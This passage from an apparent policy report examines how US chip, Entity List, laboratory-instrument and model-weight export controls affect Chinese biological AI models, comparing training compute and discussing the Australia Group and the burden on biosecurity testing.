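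The newest of these models is a university project. *Trion-1* (2026) describes a single model that handles protein sequences, structures and ordinary language. On 449 proteins, the model's predicted structures scored 0.86 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Meta's ESMFold, from 2022, scored 0.94, ByteDance's DPLM-2.1 scored 0.93, and the open version of ESM3 scored 0.90. The comparison leaves out AlphaFold-style programs, which look up related sequences and are usually more accurate.

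On 481 written questions about proteins, the better of Trion-1's two versions came within one correct answer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude was clearly better at designing proteins from a written description, producing a usable sequence for 84% of requests, compared with 62% for Trion-1. Trion-1 is a specialized model, while Claude is a general one, the kind that chip controls are more likely to affect.

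Trion-1's training also shows how a university can benefit from compute it does not have. The team started from Qwen3-4B, a small general model that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens and published. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba's training run took 8.6e23 FLOP, more than xTrimoPGLM's entire training.

Chinese chemistry models have needed so little compute that chip controls could hardly have affected them. Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said in 2026 that a drug discovered by generative AI had entered late-stage trials and that the company behind it was listed in Hong Kong (The Standard, *BioMap to set up biocomputing platform in Northern Metropolis*). Such trials test whether a drug works in patients, which is a much harder standard to meet than a good prediction score.

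### Huawei's and other Chinese chips

A large biological model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the controls can't stop this work. The best recent example of such training is from outside biology. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model that its developers trained, tested and ran entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. They had to rebuild parts of the program because some standard software for Nvidia's chips has no Huawei version. They could leave much of the rest unchanged because an adapter redirects commands meant for an Nvidia chip.

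A protein language model uses nearly the same operations as a text model, so a team that can train a text model on Huawei's Ascend chips should be able to train a protein model on them too. Structure predictors in the AlphaFold family use more unusual operations and would take more work to convert. But in 2022, a group that included Huawei and Peking University released one, MEGA-Protein, written in Huawei's own AI software to run on Ascend chips.

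Slides from Tsinghua University (2023) list the Ascend 910 and processors from two other Chinese makers, Hygon and Sunway, alongside Nvidia's A100 as hardware for GLM-130B. xTrimoPGLM borrowed from GLM-130B, so BioMap had a possible path to Chinese chips, but it used A100s.

BioMap's continued use of Nvidia's software is consistent with Chinese developers' general preference for Nvidia's chips. But the extra cost of switching to Chinese chips matters less for a training run of 6e23 FLOP than for one of 1e26 FLOP.

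### Signs of a shortage

In the documented training runs, Chinese biological models have not kept pace with Western ones in compute, as they would have if the controls had no effect on biology. The largest Chinese model in 2023 used about seven times as much training compute as the largest Western one. ESM3 used nearly twice as much as that Chinese model in 2024, and Evo 2 used almost four times as much in 2025. A supporter of the controls could reasonably take this as evidence that China used up its old chips and then fell behind.

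That reading depends on very few models. BioMap hasn't published enough about the latest xTrimo to calculate its training compute, and a single large run could have closed the gap. The Western lead hasn't grown since Evo 2, because EDEN and ESMC 6B took less compute than Evo 2 did.

Chinese developers have kept up better on speed and accuracy. Baidu reproduced AlphaFold 3 faster than its American rivals did, and ByteDance's small protein model nearly matched ESMFold's accuracy. A chip shortage should have slowed this kind of work too, since reproducing a model without its code takes many experiments. But these models take much less compute than Evo 2, so they don't show that Chinese developers could have trained a larger one.

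China's general models are better evidence on that point. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took an estimated six times as much compute as Evo 2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 more than twice as much. Chinese companies therefore had enough chips to train a biological model of record size but used them for general models, as Meta and Google DeepMind did in the West.

The controls might have influenced that choice. When chips are scarce, a company gives up more by lending a thousand of them to its biologists for three months, and a project with uncertain profits is an obvious one to cut. Alibaba and Tencent have complained about scarcity in general, but neither has blamed it for a smaller biological model. Wei Liu says the main obstacles for AI in biotechnology are gaps in knowledge, the high cost of checking predictions in the laboratory, and a shortage of data. He may have had reasons not to mention chips,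 since BioMap works with Nvidia and wants to attract investors.

### Data, money and publication

A shortage of data probably explains more of the gap than a shortage of chips does. Cheng and colleagues, at BioMap and Tsinghua, found that a developer with ten times the compute should make a model that predicts the next amino acid about four times as large and train it on three times as much data. Applied to xTrimoPGLM, that would mean about 3 trillion tokens. The largest dataset they could assemble from public sources had 194 billion unique amino acids, so the model would have to train on each one about fifteen times. That kind of repetition had held back their smaller models.

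Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were still training xTrimoPGLM on more tokens, yet their revised paper of December 2024 gives the same total of 1 trillion tokens. They may have run out of chips, but it is at least as likely that further passes through the same proteins stopped helping. *Deep Learning for Genomics*, a review of the field, notes that gains from greater size were already leveling off at xTrimoPGLM's scale.

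Developers of DNA models have more data than developers of protein models. NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, puts the model's dataset at 8.85 trillion DNA letters, about 45 times the number of amino acids in Cheng and colleagues' collection. So part of the Western lead since 2023 comes from a move into DNA, which gave developers a reason to use more compute. Most of that DNA data is public, and Chinese developers could have used it too. BGI also has one of the world's largest sequencing operations, so a lack of data can't easily explain why Genos is smaller than Evo 2.

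BioMap also seems to be looking for better data. In September 2026 it agreed to build a cell model with MGI Tech, a DNA sequencer maker that began as part of BGI (证券时报's *百图生科与华大智造达成战略合作 联合构建专属细胞大模型*). A sequencer company can help produce new measurements, which extra chips can't replace.

Money limits the number of training runs more than the size of each run. Training xTrimoPGLM for five and a half months would have cost about $4.5 million at $1.50 an hour for each A100. BioMap had raised more than $200 million by March 2026, according to 唐, so it could afford another run of that size. But it was still losing money, and its own drugs had not reached human trials. 唐 reports that investors had become more interested in clinical results than in technical promise. Since BioMap was preparing to sell shares, it may benefit more from a laboratory robot than from a larger model.

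BioMap also has less reason to publish than it did in 2023. It now sells software based on xTrimo to drug companies, and a detailed account of the model's training would help competitors. If Chinese companies have become more secretive while the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, still publishes everything about Evo 2, the gap in published compute will be larger than the real gap.

Open Western models may also reduce Chinese ambitions to build biological models. A Chinese laboratory that can download Evo 2 or ESMC 6B for free has little reason to spend millions on training an equivalent. The best American general models are closed, however, so a Chinese company that wants one of its own has to train it. This may be why Chinese companies have used so much more compute on general models than on biological ones. These incentives would exist with or without chip controls.

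### Secret and military work

Civilian developers publish to win customers, investors and scientific credit. A weapons institute has none of these reasons, so its models may be unpublished. They could be larger than anything BioMap has described if the government gave the institute priority access to scarce chips, or smaller if it had a small budget, was on the Entity List and had no safe way to rent chips abroad.

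Any Chinese institute with a few servers can run published models such as xTrimoPGLM, Protenix or Evo 2, so a gap between Chinese and Western developers doesn't mean that Chinese scientists have worse tools. The gap might matter if the best biological models became closed, as the best general models already are.

The published tests cover tasks that scientists need for medicine, such as predicting a protein's shape or stability. Good results on these tests don't show whether the models would help a weapons program.

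Outsiders also could not rule out a large secret model by watching for the computing it needs. An ordinary commercial data center could hold the about 730 H100s needed to match Evo 2's training compute in three months without attracting attention.

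## Controls on institutes, laboratory instruments and model weights

Besides restricting chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since 2020 tried withholding American goods from biological institutes, requiring export licenses for laboratory machines that produce data for AI models, and controlling the weights of finished models. A group of mostly Western governments has controlled pathogens, chemicals and laboratory equipment for much longer. Unlike chip controls, some of these measures can hinder laboratory work directly.

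### Listing institutes

In December 2021 BIS added the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, a major research organization of the Chinese military, and eleven of its institutes to the Entity List. The institutes work on subjects ranging from blood transfusion and veterinary medicine to microbiology and toxicology. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), BIS said only that they use biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* reported that the Commerce Department did not elaborate.

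Other officials gave different reasons. One cited gene editing, human performance enhancement and links between brains and machines, according to a Financial Times report summarized by CCAS, a research center in New Delhi. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Acts to Deter Misuse of Biotechnology, Other U.S. Technologies*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo accused China of using biotechnology to control its people and repress minorities. None of the officials mentioned biological weapons in these explanations, although the State Department had expressed concern that April about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions.

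Listing an institute restricts far more goods than a chip rule does. China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences needs a license for anything subject to American export rules, including replacement pumps and gaming cards that other Chinese laboratories can buy freely, and BIS refuses these licenses by default. But goods made abroad with little American content usually fall outside those rules, and a distributor in China might resell American goods to the academy without asking BIS. Akin Gump's *Prominent Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences is Added to Export Control* (2021) advised American universities that work with the academy to check whether they might send it anything that needs a license. They could still share published research.

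BIS has also listed several companies in the BGI group, China's best-known DNA sequencing business. It listed two BGI subsidiaries in 2020 over genetic analysis used in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In March 2023 it added BGI Research and two other BGI companies, citing surveillance and a risk that their work would benefit military programs. BGI denies involvement in human rights abuses. In September 2025 BIS added two Beijing biotechnology companies, Tianyi Huiyuan and Tsingke.

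BIS's listing of BGI Research didn't stop that large, well-equipped organization from training a genomic model. BGI Research launched Genos two and a half years after the listing, though it might have built a bigger model otherwise. A listing could hinder laboratory work more, because an institute may depend on an American supplier for parts and chemicals that it can't download or borrow.

China called the 2021 listings groundless and said its biotechnology served human welfare. It retaliated much more forcefully when BIS tried to extend listings to companies owned by listed organizations.

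### The affiliates rule

Entity List restrictions usually don't apply to a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hasn't named, even if a listed organization owns it outright. A listed institute could set up a subsidiary with a new name to do its buying. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to stop this, known to exporters as the Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically applies a listed organization's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations.

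Exporters have to add together the stakes that listed organizations hold in a company. If one owns 30% and another owns 20%, the rule covers the company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule also covers that company's majority-owned subsidiaries. But it is based on ownership, not control, so a listed institute could appoint most of a company's directors without bringing the company under the rule.

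That limit matters in Chinese biotechnology. FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025) alleges that the Chinese military has extensive ties to BGI and the sequencer maker MGI Tech, and can use their research. Such ties may not involve share ownership. The rule also applies only downward, from an owner to the companies it owns, so listing BGI Research would not restrict its parent or a sister company.

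BIS enforced the rule for about six weeks. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States then agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule was due to return after November 9, 2026. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments extended their truce in September 2026, and BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 to match.

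In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for the extra two months. The timing suggests that the rule has become something to bargain with. A control that BIS can suspend in return for magnets won't reliably keep equipment from a weapons institute, which can buy it during the suspension.

### Instruments that produce data

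A shortage of data has probably limited biological models more than a shortage of chips has. BIS acted on similar reasoning in January 2025, when it began requiring licenses for two kinds of laboratory machine. It argued in *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) that the machines are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets". A government can try to slow the production of new data, although nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

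The first machine is the high-parameter flow cytometer. Scientists attach fluorescent dyes to particular proteins in or on cells, then send the cells past a laser one at a time. Detectors record the colors, which indicate how much of each protein a cell carries. The rule covers machines with at least 26 detectors or channels, and those that record each dye's full spectrum so that scientists can tell similar colors apart. A machine that measures 30 features of 10,000 cells a second produces a lot of data:

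30 × 10,000 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.1 billion measurements an hour

The second machine combines liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture into its parts, with mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of each molecule. The rule covers machines specially designed for "top-down" work, which measures proteins whole. This shows which chemical changes occur together on one molecule. Most protein laboratories first cut proteins into small pieces, which are easier to measure, but they can lose that information by doing so.

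BIS set out the licensing terms in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). Exports to close allies need no license, and exports to many other countries qualify for an exception. License applications for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea face a presumption of denial. The rule exempts machines that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized as medical devices, so a Chinese hospital can still buy some cytometers for diagnosing patients. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) notes that BIS previously controlled both machines only lightly.

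BIS lists human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and new synthetic materials first among the uses that concern it, and "possibly" biological weapons last. FDD, which supports the rule, put more weight on biological weapons and urged the Trump administration to treat the new controls as a starting point.

The best-known biological models weren't trained on data from the cytometers and mass spectrometers that the rule covers, which weakens BIS's reasoning. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences and ESMC on protein sequences, most of which scientists infer from DNA. AlphaFold also needed protein structures, which laboratories determine with X-rays and electron microscopes. Cytometers and mass spectrometers could supply data for models of whole cells or of protein interactions, but the rule left out the DNA sequencers that produced most of the training data in use today.

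Export controls on DNA sequencers would probably have achieved little, because MGI Tech makes them in China. For several months in 2025, China barred the American company Illumina from selling sequencers there, which suggests that losing access to American machines wouldn't hurt it much.

American companies have a stronger position in the two machines that BIS did choose, but they have foreign competitors. Becton Dickinson, Beckman Coulter and Cytek are leading American makers of flow cytometers, and Sony makes them in Japan. The American companies Thermo Fisher and Bruker make many of their best mass spectrometers in Germany, and Japan's Shimadzu makes them too. BIS can restrict a foreign-made machine only if it has enough American content or some other link to American jurisdiction. Chinese companies also make cytometers, and the rule gives them a reason to make better ones. Critics expect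 chip controls to backfire in the same way.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the rule's effect. BIS forecast about 1,170 extra license applications a year, but that doesn't show how many machines Chinese laboratories would go without. It expected the year-long suspension of the Affiliates Rule to save only 245 applications. BIS also began requiring exporters to file a record of each shipment of these machines to China and other countries of concern, so it should know how many go there legally. Machines that Chinese laboratories bought before 2025 still work, and a good cytometer can last a decade.

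### Model weights

The Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 1e26 FLOP or more to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that weights most need protection because developers often publish a model's design and code, and rivals can otherwise work these out more easily than they can train new weights. It wanted companies to store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security, since weights could be stolen even from an ally's data center.

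BIS justified the rule partly with the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. No such model came near the threshold:

1e26 ÷ 2.25e24 ≈ 44

Even Evo 2 would have needed 44 times as much training compute to reach the threshold. President Biden's 2023 threshold for reporting on biological models was a thousand times lower. Some leading general models might also have fallen below the new threshold, since Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6e25 FLOP.

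A lower threshold for biology would have covered few models, because the rule applied only to those with closed weights. A threshold of 1e23 FLOP could have covered the largest version of ESM3, whose developer kept the weights private. Evo 2 and ESMC 6B would still have been exempt, because anyone can download their weights.

The rule would still have let a foreign institute use general models through an account, because account users receive answers rather than weights. It might have made theft harder by forcing companies to secure weights that they stored abroad, but it couldn't have stopped a government from stealing weights from a server in California.

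Companies never had to comply with any of this, and BIS's remote access rule formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight adds that BIS also removed a companion provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad. BIS did not replace them with a general control on weights. Its 2026 order requiring Anthropic to get a license before providing Mythos and Fable to foreigners was more direct, since it named the models and covered people who only use them.

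### Why published models are exempt

American export rules generally don't cover information or software that its owner has published without restricting who may pass it on, or most fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Without these exclusions, a biologist would need a license to post a paper that someone in Tehran might read. The exclusions also mean that the Academy of Military Medical Sciences can download Evo 2 without anyone breaking export law, because even the Entity List covers only items that are subject to the rules.

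Using public data does not by itself qualify developers for the exemption. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a company's private test results don't qualify, and that a model trained entirely on public data can produce new information that the rules may control.

BIS has some discretion over the exemption. In 2020 it brought certain files for 3D-printing guns back under its rules even when someone posts them online, and it could try to do the same for a few dangerous biological models. Courts might object, because in 1999 a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as protected speech, in a decision it later withdrew. A judge might treat weights differently from source code, because they are long lists of numbers that few people can read.

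Changing the law would do nothing about model weights that people already have. Thousands of scientists, many of them outside the United States, could hold copies of a popular model. A control could work only for models that developers haven't yet released, and someone would have to identify the dangerous ones first.

Public sequence data is also hard to control. The main American, European and Japanese databases exchange their contents daily, so closing one would leave the same data available in the others. Since April 2025 the United States has restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' genetic data to China and several other countries, under a national security program separate from export controls. That program protects information about people and does not stop anyone from downloading public protein or microbial sequences.

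### The Australia Group

The oldest of these efforts began with chemical weapons. After Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s, investigators found that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients legally from Western companies. Australia invited other governments to coordinate their export controls, and the resulting Australia Group first met in 1985. It now has 43 members, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not members.

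Members agree on common lists, which each enforces under its own laws. The lists cover precursors (chemicals that can be turned into weapons), pathogens and toxins, and equipment such as certain fermenters and chemical reactors. If one member refuses an export, it tells the others, which are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This keeps a buyer from getting around a refusal by going to another member.

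The next table shows how American rules treat the same goods for three buyers. The entries apply if the seller knows of no weapons use and the German laboratory is buying only for itself.

| Item | Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Unlisted Chinese laboratory | German laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Usually refused | Case by case | No license needed |
| Gaming card below the chip thresholds | Usually refused | No license needed | No license needed |
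| 30-channel research cytometer | Usually refused | Usually refused | No license needed |
| Equipment on the Australia Group's biological list | Usually refused | Case by case | No license needed |
| Published biological model | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

Fermenters, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded, and Iraq provides some of the best evidence of how much equipment controls can hinder a weapons program. In the late 1980s, before the Australia Group had agreed on its biological lists, Iraq tried to buy three large fermenters from a Swiss company, but the sale failed for lack of an export license. United Nations inspectors later found that Iraq's weapons program had taken equipment from civilian veterinary facilities instead. By early 1991, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

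So the refusal inconvenienced Iraq and perhaps delayed it, but didn't stop it from getting a weapon. A country with a large drug industry would have even more civilian equipment to take. China makes fermenters, reactors and most common laboratory supplies itself, so the controls probably hinder its institutes much less than they hindered Iraq. North Korea has a smaller civilian industry to draw on, so losing a foreign supplier would hinder it more.

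Enforcement is also imperfect. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of sending chemicals to Syria without the required licenses between 2014 and 2016, when international inspectors were still investigating chemical attacks there. But the shipments were easier to trace than model weights would be. They weighed hundreds of tons and left customs records, whereas a copied weights file may leave no trace outside the computer it came from.

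Equipment controls can also come with inspections. In February 2022 BIS put two units of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes drugs for other companies, on a list of buyers it had been unable to check. The company said it imported controlled American parts for bioreactors. BIS removed both units from the list by the end of that year, after checking that they were using the goods as promised. It is easier for an inspector to check how a bioreactor is being used than how a chip is.

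### Harm to biosecurity research

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that, in AI model testing, rules that keep dangerous knowledge from weapons programs can also keep it from the people trying to prevent attacks. Testers ask a model for dangerous help and record what it gets right, so their notes may contain information that the rules control. Many of the best testers are foreign nationals, and sharing the notes with them can count as an export even inside the United States.

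The licensing burden depends on which department's rules apply. BIS requires no license to share many kinds of controlled biological information with citizens of Australia Group countries. The State Department's stricter rules on military technology cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and their usual exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't extend to information about such agents. A first license from either department can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks.

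An American tester might also worry about a ban on services that "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing shouldn't fall under the ban, but BIS hasn't said so explicitly. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization.

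This criticism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name any test that a licensing delay weakened, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Companies can also apply for licenses that last several years, so they would not need a new one for every model.

Controls on institutes and instruments could also slow medical research. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences helped develop one of China's Covid-19 vaccines, and immunologists everywhere use high-parameter cytometers to study how the body responds to infection. If Chinese scientists take longer to understand a new disease, people in other countries may suffer too. BIS's medical exemption helps hospitals more than research laboratories, which often need newer machines that no regulator has approved for patient care.

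Supporters can reply that the rules also give companies a reason to test. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer might have made an illegal export if its released model gave controlled information to foreign users. A company that takes this risk seriously will want to check what its model reveals before selling it. They therefore want to keep the controls but exempt approved testers, including foreigners from low-risk countries, if the testers screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. That would remove most of the delay without making it easier for a weapons institute to buy equipment.
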